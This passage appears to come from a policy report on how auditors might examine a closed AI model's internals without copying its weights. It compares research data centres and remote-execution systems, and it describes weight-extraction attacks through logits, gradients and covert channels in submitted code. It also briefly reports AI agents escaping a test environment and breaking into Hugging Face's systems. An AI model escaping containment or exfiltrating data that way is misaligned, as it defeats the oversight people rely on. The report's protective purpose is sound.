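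OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers had suggested, as one defence, stopping customers from combining the bias with log-probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times more expensive. The attack is still possible, because an attacker can adjust the biases until a different token comes out on top and infer the logits from that. Removing the bias option would be more effective, but customers use it for legitimate purposes such as blocking unwanted words. Adding enough noise to the logits also works, but it makes the model less useful.

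The restrictions on customers would not stop an auditor who receives full logits by agreement. For a model with a width of 8,192, slightly more than 8,192 varied prompts would be enough. Adding noise would still help, but it would also make the auditor's measurements less precise.

The loss would be limited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix would have about 819 million numbers, or less than 0.1% of a model with a trillion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. Finlayson and colleagues argue that developers should consider leaving the weakness in place, because outsiders can use the set of logits a model can produce as a signature to detect a change of model.

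### Why gradients reveal more

The linear model f(x) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ has two weights, 3 and 5, and its gradient with respect to the input is (3, 5). A single gradient query therefore reveals every weight, whereas someone who sees only outputs needs two queries, or 784 for a linear model with 784 inputs.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this idea to networks with one hidden layer of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and its output is zero if the sum is negative. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear model and its gradient stays constant. The method searches along a random line through the input space for points where the gradient jumps. Each jump reveals one unit's weights, except for their sign and scale, and a few ordinary outputs then supply the rest of what is needed to reproduce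 the network's behaviour. The number of queries depends on the number of hidden units but not on the number of inputs.

They also trained copies of larger image classifiers to match the originals' gradients as well as their outputs. For a small convolutional network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. Gradients helped less with more complex networks. For the deeper VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients cut the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy about tenfold. Averaging each gradient over several noisy versions of the image, a common way to make gradient-based explanations clearer, gave almost no protection.

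These networks were tiny by today's standards, and a copy can classify images equally well without having the same weights. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why earlier attacks aimed at near-exact copies do not scale to commercial language models, including that the models are large, contain attention blocks and accept only whole tokens from users. However, an auditor with access to internals may not be limited to whole tokens. RAND describes an interface for trusted researchers that accepts any list of numbers in place of a token's embedding and can return gradients with respect to that list.

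### Why counting bytes is not enough

A linear probe is far too small to hide a useful copy of a model, though size alone may be a poor test of what an auditor should be allowed to take away. Suppose a model has a hidden width of 8,192 and a trillion weights, and stores each number in two bytes. A linear probe would have 8,193 numbers and take up about 16 kilobytes. The weights would take up two terabytes, about 120 million times as much.

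Suppose one step inside the model is a square linear map, y = M·x, where x and y each have 8,192 numbers. M has 8,192 × 8,192, or about 67 million, weights, which take up 134 megabytes. An auditor who records y for 8,192 linearly independent values of x has 268 megabytes of activations and can solve for every weight in M, even though the recorded data contains no weights.

If the auditor can choose the inputs, the calculation is trivial. For a 2 × 2 map, the input (1, 0) gives the first column of M and (0, 1) gives the second. The auditor already knows the inputs, so for the full-size map only the 134 megabytes of outputs have to leave the building.

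Leaking a very small file can also do great harm. RAND recommends encrypting stored weights with keys of at least 256 bits, which is 32 bytes. Anyone who already has the encrypted file needs only the key to decrypt it.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes of data leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Within that limit, the risk depends on what the data contains.

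Real networks are harder to copy than a single linear map. They have nonlinear steps between their linear maps, so activations from before and after a whole layer mix the effects of several matrices. Attention also makes the result for one token depend on the tokens before it. An auditor who can only enter text has little control over the activations in the middle of the model, and if those are too similar, rounding errors can make the recovered weights badly wrong.

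How hard the weights are to copy depends on the interface. A feed-forward block typically consists of one matrix, a nonlinear step and another matrix. An auditor who can record each matrix's inputs and outputs can solve for each one separately as a linear problem. If the auditor can also replace activations during a run, they can choose inputs that make this easier. A developer can make copying harder by releasing activations only from the ends of layers and by averaging them over many tokens.

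### What each kind of result gives away

The table ranks what an auditor might receive, from least to most revealing. The model is the same as before, with 100 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| Result | Size | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Summary score | A few bytes | How the model did on one test |
| Probe | 16 kilobytes | The hidden width, and a pattern of activations that goes with some property |
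| Steering vector | 16 kilobytes | Much the same, plus a way to change the behaviour of any copy of the model whose activations can be edited |
| Full logits | 200 kilobytes per token | The score of every alternative token and, with enough lists, the width and final matrix |
| Raw activations | 1.6 gigabytes per 1,000 tokens | The number of layers, traces of the text, and data for reconstructing parts of the layers |
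| Gradients | 16 kilobytes per token for the input, two terabytes for all the weights | How the output responds to each number, which in the simplest models gives the weights themselves |

This ranking is only rough, because quantity matters too. Ten thousand lists of logits reveal more about the weights than one list of activations.

Processing can also make a result much safer to release. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments used 256-number summaries. At two bytes per number, the summaries of one layer for 3,000 responses would take up about 1.5 megabytes. An auditor could train a good probe on that file but could not learn even the model's hidden width from it.

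The ranking also assumes that each result is correctly labeled. RAND warns that code which reads one weight at a time can be run repeatedly until it has read them all. An interface that lets an engineer define any loss function and returns the loss is just as unsafe, because the "loss" could be the value of a chosen weight. A developer that accepts an auditor's code therefore has to check how the code produces each number, as well as set rules for which results may leave its systems.

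### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are unusually large for a secret. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) suggests that a developer might cap the data leaving its servers so tightly that even an attacker with full control of the servers could not get the weights out, while customers could still use the model. Anthropic has included limits of this kind in its ASL-3 security measures, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

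RAND proposed specific figures for two of its five security levels. Security Level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and malicious insiders. It allows three kinds of access to the weights:

- Researchers use functions that the security team has reviewed and found difficult to abuse.
- Researchers run any code they like, but total output stays below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights per year.
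- Researchers work without output limits on an isolated network, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave.

For the second option, RAND gives the example of a server that can send out 400 kilobytes per hour. It also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts.

Security Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by leading state-backed hackers. It calls for hardware that limits the total yearly output of all connections, including customer traffic, to perhaps 5% of the size of the weights. RAND says more research is needed to set this figure accurately.

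The table shows what these limits would mean for a model of two terabytes.

| Limit | Output allowed per year |
|---|---|
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 3.5 gigabytes |
| 1% of the weights | 20 gigabytes |
| 5% of the weights | 100 gigabytes |
| One gigabyte per month for each of 50 accounts | 600 gigabytes |

The example quotas exceed the 1% limit. The excess is larger than it looks, because a thief does not need every bit of every weight. RAND recommends assuming that a stolen model would work well with only four bits per weight, which would shrink this one to 500 gigabytes. Fifty accounts using their full quotas could send that out in ten months. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends limiting uploads to the minimum that legitimate work requires.

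To allow for such shortcuts, RAND advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. The 1% limit would then be two gigabytes per year. The raw activations for a single text of 1,000 tokens would use up most of that, but an auditor could take away more than 100,000 probes. The limit would still allow enough outputs to determine 14 of the square linear maps described above, so it would prevent theft of the whole model but not of every part. RAND was unsure whether such a small share of the weights would be useful to a thief.

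Some of the experts RAND consulted thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it. Views on extracting a model's weights through queries ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". The calculations here support output limits as a defence against wholesale copying, as long as developers do not rely on them for anything else.

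The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft for RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It requires a physical cap on outbound data, but each developer sets the cap according to the size of its model and the threats it faces. Interpretability work that needs the weights must take place inside "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks within a single building where only tested and signed code may run. To stay under the cap, Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results and extracting only the necessary information before anything leaves.

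An auditor could work under these rules by training a probe inside the secure environment and taking out only the probe or its scores. Exploratory work would be slower, because each new piece of code would need approval. Standard tools might not be allowed. RAND noted in 2024 that popular interpretability software gave users full access to the weights, and so did not meet even Security Level 3.

Limits on outbound data do little to protect the other things developers fear losing, because these can be very small. A training method fits in a sentence, and a private conversation fits in a few kilobytes. An auditor who has steered a model so that it no longer refuses could obtain a page of dangerous instructions, which is smaller than a probe. To guard against these losses, developers have to control who may run which operations, on what data, and who sees the replies.

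## How do research data centres let outsiders work on confidential records?

Statistical agencies hold census forms, tax records and company accounts that researchers want to analyse but the agencies must keep secret. Many agencies run research data centres, controlled physical or virtual facilities where approved researchers can analyse these records but not take them away. A developer who wants auditors to study a model without copying it faces a similar problem. The centres have handled this problem for more than twenty years, though not all of their rules would suit an audit.

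### One researcher's route through a US centre

The US Census Bureau and its partner institutions run the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), which proposes similar facilities for auditing online platforms, reports that the centers have 37 locations and support hundreds of projects a year.

An economist who wants to know whether small factories raise wages after they start exporting needs the confidential records behind published tables, because the tables do not follow individual factories from year to year. Under the Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), the economist first discusses with the administrator of the centre where the work will take place whether the project fits the Bureau's mandate, is feasible and is likely to benefit the Bureau's own programs. Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program* adds that a proposal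 needs scientific merit and a reason why public data are not enough. Approval should take 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), or longer if a state or local government must also agree.

The economist also needs "Special Sworn Status", which requires fingerprinting, a background investigation and a lifelong oath of confidentiality. *The Researcher Handbook* (2024), the Census Bureau's guide for users of the centres, limits access to people who have lived in the US for at least three of the past five years. Anyone who discloses confidential information faces a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The census statute sets a maximum fine of $5,000, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a more general law on fines may override it.

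After completing annual security training, the economist can enter the lab with a badge, but may not let anyone else in, even a colleague who has forgotten theirs. The lab's computers are "thin clients", which have no hard drives and only display work that runs on the Bureau's servers. The building holds no census or tax files. The lab's network has no connection to email or the internet, and researchers may not bring in laptops or USB drives, though they may keep their phones.

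The economist can use standard statistical software such as Stata, SAS and R. To bring in other data or programs, they must ask the Bureau's staff to upload them. They may study only the approved question, using only the approved data. The Bureau rarely lets a project expand its scope, allows at most two expansions per project, and will not release results outside the approved scope.

Everything, including handwritten notes, must be reviewed before it leaves the lab. Until then, the economist may not tell an outside colleague even whether exporting seemed to raise or lower wages, though results this simple can get a faster review. In return for access, the project must give the Bureau annual progress reports, at least one working paper, and a technical report explaining how to reproduce the promised benefits.

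### Accreditation in the UK and terminals in France

The UK's Office for National Statistics runs the Secure Research Service. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, both the researcher and the project need accreditation, which a Research Accreditation Panel oversees. The UK Statistics Authority publishes the results in its *Public Registers*. *Researcher approvals and training*, a guide for users of Scottish data, says accrediting a researcher takes about three to five weeks. Less experienced researchers may get only provisional status, and the Scottish service then requires a fully accredited team member to supervise them.

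The UK also accredits the facilities, so an outside body checks the organization that guards the data as well as the people who use it. For example, the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments* gives the result of a 2026 review of Digital Health and Care Wales, which prepares health data for research. The reviewers rated it "capable" on security but only "maturing" on capability, and it must seek full re-accreditation in September 2027.

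In France, researchers work on confidential records through the Centre d'accès sécurisé aux données (CASD). INSEE, the national statistics institute, created it in 2010 (INSEE, *The Secure Data Access Centre (CASD)*). CASD is now a separate non-profit public body, and its six members include INSEE, the central bank and the national research agency CNRS (Marquier 2025, *Le CASD*). More than 40 organizations supply it with data, and CASD (2025) reports that 72% of projects use data from more than one of them.

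CASD users can work without travelling to a lab by using an SD-Box, a dedicated terminal that connects over an encrypted channel to a closed group of servers called the "Bubble". According to CASD's director, Gadouche (2024), these terminals are the only way in, all the user's programs run inside the Bubble, and users cannot reach the internet from their workspace. Users must log in with a personal smartcard and a biometric check, which makes it hard to lend an account to a colleague.

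### The Five Safes

In early 2003, ONS staff proposed a virtual research data centre to the agency's board, along with a framework for thinking about its risks. Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, describe how it began with four parts and had gained a fifth, "safe data", by 2008. A New Zealand researcher later suggested the name "Five Safes". The parts are questions about any plan to share data:

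- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Safe people:** can the data's owner trust the users to handle it properly?
- **Safe settings:** how well does the place or computer system protect the data?
- **Safe data:** does the data contain more detail than the project needs?
- **Safe outputs:** could the published results reveal something confidential?

"Safe" here means a scale, and a good plan can score low on some scales if it scores high on others. Green and Ritchie compare three ways to release the same dataset:

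| Release | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | No control | No control | No control | No control | Fully anonymous |
| Download under licence | Online application | Licence terms | Online guidance | No control | Reduced detail, such as little geography |
| Secure facility | Human review | Compulsory training | Isolated computers | Staff check everything | Almost full detail, without names |

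An agency has to judge the five parts together because each depends on the others. Careful training makes people less likely to misuse a computer system, and a well-designed system makes their mistakes less likely or less harmful. Experts can work on each part separately at first, but must then check that their assumptions about the other parts hold.

Green and Ritchie do not think anyone can reduce this judgement to a single score. Software can calculate to many decimal places the risk that a table identifies someone, but the result depends on guesses about what an attacker knows and wants. The Five Safes framework does not guarantee good decisions. One UK government organization describes itself as "Five Safes compliant", a label Green and Ritchie call meaningless.

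### Growth, delays and a breach

Demand for secure access has grown. The Secure Research Service had just over 600 live projects in November 2022, according to ADR UK's *Thematic research review* (2023). ONS counted 868 in July 2026, including 254 that had started in the previous 12 months. CASD had 1,956 active user accounts in May 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and has served 8,330 users from 1,237 institutions since its launch.

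Researchers complain that access is slow and favours established institutions, and their complaints are partly justified under the US rules. An approval that takes 24 weeks could use up much of a short research contract. Fees differ between centres, and the Census Bureau warns researchers that they may lose their current rate if they change employer. Researchers who do not live near a centre have to travel unless they qualify for remote access.

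Some reforms have made access simpler. US statistical agencies now share a standard application process, though approval still takes 12 to 24 weeks, and the Census Bureau lets some researchers work remotely. The UK Data Service's *Important changes to the process for applying for Accredited Researcher Status* (2025) explains that ONS closed its old accreditation system in April 2025 and began replacing it with two new ones. ONS has since reversed one of its larger plans. ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* reports that a newer platform, the Integrated Data Service, no longer accepts applications for outside research, and that ONS will keep the older Secure Research Service indefinitely.

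A serious breach at UK Biobank in 2026 shows what can happen when access is easier. The charity holds health data on about 500,000 volunteers. From 2012, it let approved researchers download data with names removed. In 2024, it moved nearly all new work to an online platform and blocked downloads of its own files. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records.

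In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank (2026) describes three such listings, one of which offered records on all 500,000 participants. Two of the hospitals involved said someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people responsible altered the data and then exported it. It also believes nobody bought the data through the listings. Its account relies heavily on information from the institutions that it could not independently verify.

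UK Biobank banned the institutions and closed the platform to everyone. In a reopening notice in *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) promised phased access from September, with no downloads at first and automated checks of results by early 2027. All projects got six extra months. In mid-September, researchers were still asking when they could resume work, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) describes a staged reopening still under way in December.

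UK Biobank had described its access rules as aligned with the Five Safes, yet people could borrow accounts and nobody checked outputs. Either preventing account borrowing or checking outputs might have stopped the two thefts that the hospitals described. The consequences also fell on every honest user of the platform. A developer that lost its weights through one auditor might similarly shut out all the others.

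### Safe projects: who chooses the questions?

The Census Bureau gives economists access to records that factories supplied. It usually has little at stake in what they find, because their studies are not about the Bureau. A developer that controlled access to its own model, however, would be deciding who may investigate the developer and on what terms.

A rule that every project must benefit the host is reasonable for a statistical agency, but it would let a developer approve audits that improve its product and refuse those likely to embarrass it. The Bureau's rules make some allowance for this. Most outsiders get sworn status because they can help with the Bureau's work, but the handbook lists a separate ground for people whom federal law requires to audit, inspect or investigate the Bureau, whether or not the Bureau would find their work useful.

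Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI and the researchers had to agree on the terms themselves. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

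An independent panel like the UK's would be a better judge of an audit's purpose. The developer could still object on security grounds, but it would have to persuade the panel. Approval should cover a broad subject, such as whether the model hides its abilities, because auditors often do not know at the start which questions will matter. The Bureau's limit of two expansions would be too strict for auditors.

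### Safe people: who chooses the auditors?

An audit could easily use the same training, background checks and personal accounts. UK Biobank's experience is a reason to add a biometric check like CASD's. Auditors may also work for a developer's competitors, which is less of a concern with census records. Brundage and colleagues define "clean teams" as people who see confidential information but take no part in competitive decisions at their organization.

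Statistical agencies can rely on criminal penalties written for their own records. An auditor who breaks an ordinary confidentiality contract may face a lawsuit, and laws against stealing trade secrets may apply, but auditors are not sworn in under a law made for model audits. New penalties for stealing weights could help, provided they did not also punish auditors for reporting a danger to a regulator.

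If the developer vets the auditors, it can exclude critics and call this a security decision. Accreditation by an outside body, with a public register, would make that harder. The body should also admit newcomers, perhaps with supervised provisional status as in Scotland, because otherwise a few established firms could end up doing all the audits.

### Safe settings: who runs the room?

An auditor could use a terminal that displays results while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) adapts the research data centre for training AI on hazardous biological data. Its requirements include isolated machines, no inbound internet traffic, controlled software installation and secure access to the specialised chips that AI models need.

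Auditors of model internals would need much more freedom than an economist using a statistics package. They may have to write new tools during the audit, and long waits for each upload could take up most of their time. Some could instead send code for the developer to run.

CASD is independent of any single data supplier, which is attractive for audits, but a neutral host for AI models would need its own copy of the weights, and that copy could be stolen too. It would be safer to leave the weights with the developer and have an independent body manage the auditors' accounts, terminals and activity logs. The auditor would still have to trust the developer not to record the tests.

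The cost of such a facility is uncertain. *The Accountability Paradox* gives a rough scenario of $2–5 million for the infrastructure to audit an online platform, which does not cover running a frontier model. It also notes that the facility works only if the platform cooperates in supplying and maintaining it.

### Safe data: what if nothing can be blurred?

A research data centre can remove names, group ages into bands or omit small towns. Green and Ritchie report a suggestion that the agency decide on such changes last, once it knows who will use the data, why and where. A developer has fewer options. It can remove personal details from conversations used in the audit, average activations or withhold some layers. But if it simplifies the model itself, the auditor will be testing a different model.

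Theft is also a different risk for weights than for records. A thief could use stolen weights immediately and in full, whereas a leaked table exposes some of the people in it, and if it has no names, the thief must still work out who they are. UK Biobank says that in 14 years it has not learned of any researcher or outsider identifying a participant without that person's cooperation.

The size of the weights partly makes up for this, because limits on outbound data protect a large model better than a small table. Green and Ritchie say that when the detail in the data is fixed in advance, the other four controls have to adjust. A model audit therefore needs especially strong controls on settings and outputs, because punishment after a theft comes too late.

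### Safe outputs: who may hold back a result?

Audit results also need to be checked, since a file of test scores could hide weights or a user's conversation. The Census Bureau's reviewers look for confidential information about people and businesses. A developer's reviewers would also see findings that could hurt sales or bring in a regulator, and might be tempted to label them secret.

If an audit agreement copied the Bureau's ban on discussing results before review, an auditor who found an urgent threat could not warn anyone without the developer's permission. The agreement should therefore let the auditor report such a threat to a regulator immediately through a secure channel. For ordinary results, the agreement could give the developer a fixed time to identify specific secrets and let an independent reviewer settle any dispute.

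## Can auditors send their code to the model?

In remote execution, an analyst sends code to the holder of confidential material, who runs it and returns only the results. Statistical offices adopted it partly because many researchers could not easily travel to a research data centre. An auditor could use it to test a model's internals without entering the developer's building. It works much better for checks that the auditor can specify in advance than for open-ended searches.

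sdcTools' *Remote access issues*, a guide for statistical offices, describes the usual procedure. The researcher gets a full description of the dataset but not the data, and writes a script. Staff look through the script for commands that would list individual cases, run it, check the results and send them back. An office can save everyone time by supplying a fake dataset with the same structure as the real one, so that researchers can fix simple errors before they submit anything.

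### Three systems for confidential records

LIS, a data centre in Luxembourg, holds household surveys that many countries do not allow it to hand out. LIS's *Our Data* lists 1,060 income datasets from 54 countries and 140 wealth datasets from 25. Thousands of researchers have used these datasets, though LIS bars commercial use. Researchers write programs in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata and submit them to a system called LISSY, which usually returns results within minutes.

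LISSY automatically checks each program before running it and each result afterwards. In Stata, for example, users may not use the "list" command, which prints records, or commands that browse or delete files. LIS also forbids frequency tables of continuous variables. Few households have exactly the same income, so a frequency table of income would nearly list individual incomes. LISSY sets suspicious jobs and very long results aside for staff to review. It keeps each user's past jobs, and anyone who tries to view individual records can lose access.

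DataSHIELD, a package for the R programming language, limits the analyst to functions that the data's owner has approved. Each hospital or research group installs DataSHIELD on its own server and can keep its own log of commands there. The functions are either "assign" functions, which create something new on the server, such as a subset of patients, and return only errors and status messages, or "aggregate" functions, which return summary statistics. According to DataSHIELD (2026), software checks these outputs using thresholds that each site sets.

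Epidemiologists can therefore combine several studies without pooling the records. Suppose one hospital reports a mean blood pressure of 130 for 200 patients and another reports 140 for 300. The analyst can calculate the overall mean, (200 × 130 + 300 × 140) / 500 = 136, without seeing any patient's reading. However, Wilson (2023), who works on DataSHIELD, warns that no solution, technical or otherwise, can eliminate the risk of disclosure, and that anyone who needs to eliminate it should not make data available.

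OpenSAFELY, run by the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, lets researchers analyse the records of family doctors in England. Researchers first write code that defines the dataset they need, then test their analysis on random "dummy data" that the software generates in that form. When the code works, an approved user submits it through a jobs site, and the system runs it on the real records. Anyone can use the tools and the dummy data, so newcomers can practise before they apply.

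The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024) counts 58 million patient records, 181 projects from 32 organisations, and 86 peer-reviewed papers. At first, the government allowed only COVID-19 research, but a 2025 pilot extended this to any healthcare topic. OpenSAFELY publicly logs all activity and publishes the code for every analysis, so outsiders can see which questions researchers asked as well as the answers they chose to publish.

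### Experiments on activations

A researcher who has never seen a set of health records can still understand its columns from labels such as "age". Most of a model's activations have no known meaning, so nobody can label them in the same way. An auditor therefore needs to do more than count and average, and may want to record activations, change some of them during a run, and see how this affects the reply.

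NNsight, an open-source tool, lets researchers describe such an experiment without running the model themselves. It turns their code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations with arrows showing which results feed into which. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) calls the graph's links to the model "getters", which copy a number out of the model's computation, and "setters", which put a number back in.

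In one example, the prompt is "The truth is the". The graph sets three activations in one layer of a Llama model to 10 at the last token, and the model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher marks the final output to be saved and receives only that output.

Researchers can run the graph on their own computer or add a short instruction that sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and lets many people share them. NDIF inserts the researcher's operations among the model's own and returns whatever the researcher saved. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, using NDIF was faster than loading and running a separate copy of the model, for models with about three billion parameters or more. It was also much faster than Petals, an earlier system that sent activations to the researcher's computer for editing and back.

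NDIF serves open-weight models, which anyone with the developer's permission can download. It therefore shows how outsiders can run experiments on a model's internals remotely, but not how to keep the weights secret while they do so. Its users work on a copy of the model's parameters, so one person's experiment cannot damage the model for everyone else, but the developer of a closed model could not let auditors read even a copy. Users also have to download an outline of the model without its weights, which would reveal a closed model's architecture. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adapt the system to their security needs. That is plausible, but the adapted version would have to let users do much less.

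Developers already have similar tools for their own staff. By 2021, Anthropic had an internal system called Garçon, which let its researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster. Garçon accepted any code, so it was unsafe for several people to share one running model. Each researcher needed a separate one, which was expensive.

The UK AI Security Institute's vllm-lens takes a narrower approach. It is an add-on for vLLM, a popular program that runs a model quickly for many users at once. In each request, an auditor can ask for the activations at chosen layers or include a steering vector. vLLM processes tokens from several requests together, so vllm-lens tracks which tokens belong to which request and applies each vector only to that request's tokens. An auditor can therefore question, probe and steer a model on the same server at the same time.

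The announcement, *vLLM-Lens*, reports that recording one layer's activations made vLLM about 20% slower. The vllm-lens tool was 8 to 45 times faster than three alternatives. However, the tests ran on the cluster it had been tuned for, and a forthcoming version of NNsight was about as fast on a single chip. With vllm-lens, testing three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations took about two minutes for a 27-billion-parameter model and four and a half minutes for a trillion-parameter model.

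As released, vllm-lens reads and changes only activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Researchers may find this restrictive, but a developer would have fewer operations to check. With a similar add-on, vLLM Hook, users write a configuration file naming the internal states they want (*vLLM Hook v0*, 2026). A reviewer could read such a file in a minute. Neither design keeps anything secret by itself. According to the vllm-lens documentation, the server returns the raw activations to whoever requested them, so a developer would have to add software to keep them from leaving its systems.

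### One audit job from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a linear probe can detect lies by a closed model with a hidden width of 8,192. The auditor has 1,000 statements known to be true or false. The auditor's code prompts the model about each statement twice, once instructing it to be truthful and once instructing it to deceive.

The auditor first tests the code on two stand-in models. One is a mock model from the developer, with the real model's interface but a different size and random weights. It exposes errors such as a misspelled command, but its replies are gibberish and so contain no lies. The other is a small open model that can answer the questions, which shows whether the method works at all. Because the models differ in depth, the code selects the layer 80% of the way through instead of a fixed layer number such as 26 or 80.

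The auditor then submits the code. The developer's system compares each operation with a list of what it permits:

| What the code might request | Response |
|---|---|
| Generate 2,000 replies | Allow, and return the replies, since any customer could get them |
| Average one layer's activations over each reply | Allow, but keep the averages on the server |
| Train a linear probe on those averages and the auditor's labels | Allow, but keep the probe on the server |
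| Calculate AUROC on replies the probe has not seen | Allow, and return it to two decimal places |
| Return activations, read weights or connect to the internet | Refuse |

The second and third rows work like DataSHIELD's assign functions, and the fourth like an aggregate function. This job needs only the first four rows, so the system runs it.

Say the model gets 80 statements wrong even when told to be truthful. The job discards these as possible honest mistakes. For another 120, the model stays truthful when told to deceive, and the job sets them aside for later. That leaves 800 statements, each with one honest reply and one lie. The job trains the probe on 600 statements and tests it on the other 200, keeping both replies to a statement in the same group.

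The separate test is essential because a perfect score on the training replies wouldn't show that the probe works. The probe has 8,192 coefficients and only 1,200 training replies, so it could almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly even if the labels were random.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. If three lies scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three honest replies scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the lie would score higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. The real job compares 200 lies with 200 honest replies in the same way. Suppose it returns an AUROC of 0.91.

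The job also compares the 200 lies with the 120 truthful replies it set aside. The model gave all 320 replies after an instruction to deceive, so a probe that had only learned to detect the instruction would score about 0.5. If this second result is 0.85, the probe has probably detected something about lying itself, at least for lies of this kind.

The averages for the 1,600 main replies take up about 26 megabytes and never leave the server. The auditor receives the replies and two AUROC scores.

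### Code that smuggles data out

This job is safe for the developer only if its code does what it appears to do. A general-purpose program could return a weight disguised as an AUROC, like the false "loss" RAND warned about. It could also put the weight in an error message, or leak it one bit at a time by running for a long time to signal a one and stopping early to signal a zero. A list of banned commands like LISSY's may deter curious economists, but it would not stop a skilled thief, because no checker can predict what every possible program will do.

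An intervention graph is easier to check than ordinary code because the developer can trace every saved result back to its source. But NNsight supports 217 basic operations, and a thief could combine harmless ones in a harmful way. It would be safer to offer a few complete functions that the developer has written and tested, such as "train a probe" and "calculate AUROC".

Even approved functions can reveal secrets. Statistical offices had this problem with regression, which predicts one variable from others. If a model predicts an income of 30,000 and the office reports that the prediction was 2,000 too low, the analyst knows the income was 32,000. *Remote Access* notes that an analyst can also reproduce a confidential table with a detailed enough statistical model.

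The same trick could reveal the weights of a linear step inside the model if the auditor could train a probe with that step's output as the label. The training function should therefore accept only labels that the auditor supplied beforehand or that follow from the text of the replies.

Rounding the results limits how much data each one can leak. A score from 0.00 to 1.00 has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits. Leaking even a model compressed to 500 gigabytes would take about 600 billion scores. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only 39, so the auditors' code must never be able to read encryption keys.

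### Errors the auditor cannot see

Suppose a mistake in the code makes the probe average over the whole conversation, including the system prompt. The probe can then detect the instruction to deceive directly, and the first AUROC is 0.99. An auditor who can inspect the activations might notice the error, but a remote auditor might mistake the score for a success. The second score would reveal the error because it would be near 0.5, so an auditor should build such checks into the job from the start.

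Other errors appear only on the real model. For example, it might add a polite preamble to every reply, and the code might read the preamble as the answer. Returning the replies helps auditors find such errors. Detailed error messages would help too, but the code could also use them to smuggle data out. The developer could offer a fixed set of messages, such as "12 replies had no answer", and have staff investigate anything else. Those investigations would be slow, but the rehearsals should keep them rare.

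### Too many questions

An auditor exploring an unfamiliar model may need dozens of steps, each depending on the last. The sdcTools guide notes that an office has to check every script because it cannot know which will be useful. If the developer's staff took one working day to review each job, an audit of 20 working days would allow 20 steps. Automatic approval of standard functions would be much faster, but auditors tend to need new functions to test new ideas.

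An auditor can send many variations of a probe at once. Testing every combination of 100 layers, four ways of averaging and five kinds of lie takes 2,000 probes, which could all go in one job. But the best of 2,000 results will look good partly by luck, so the auditor should choose a probe using one set of replies and report its score on another.

Summary scores also hide useful details. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, the blue team noticed that double negatives were setting off its probes. A remote auditor who got back only an AUROC would probably have missed this. The developer could return a score for each reply so that the auditor could read the highest-scoring ones, but more data would then leave the server.

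LIS offers direct access as well as LISSY. In November 2025, it joined a UK network of SafePods, small secure rooms at universities where approved researchers can work on the data itself. Auditors could similarly explore the model during a short visit to the developer, then use remote jobs to repeat the most promising tests on each new version.

Slowness has one benefit. The Bennett Institute (2025) argues that dummy data encourages researchers to decide on a hypothesis first and discourages them from changing the analysis midway. An auditor who has to commit to a test before seeing the result is less able to keep adjusting it until the model fails or passes.

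### What the developer learns

The developer's system has to read the auditor's code and questions to run them, so remote execution does not keep test questions out of training data. If the developer also kept the probe, it could train the model to lie in ways the probe does not detect.

OpenSAFELY can publish everything because patients' medical histories do not change in response to a study. An audit could instead keep its log with an independent body and publish the code once the tests are retired. This would discourage both sides from hiding unwelcome results, but it would not stop the developer from reading the tests as they ran. A secure enclave could prevent this, but it may slow the audit. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests in which vllm-lens ran 33–38% slower inside an enclave.

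### Who pays for the computing?

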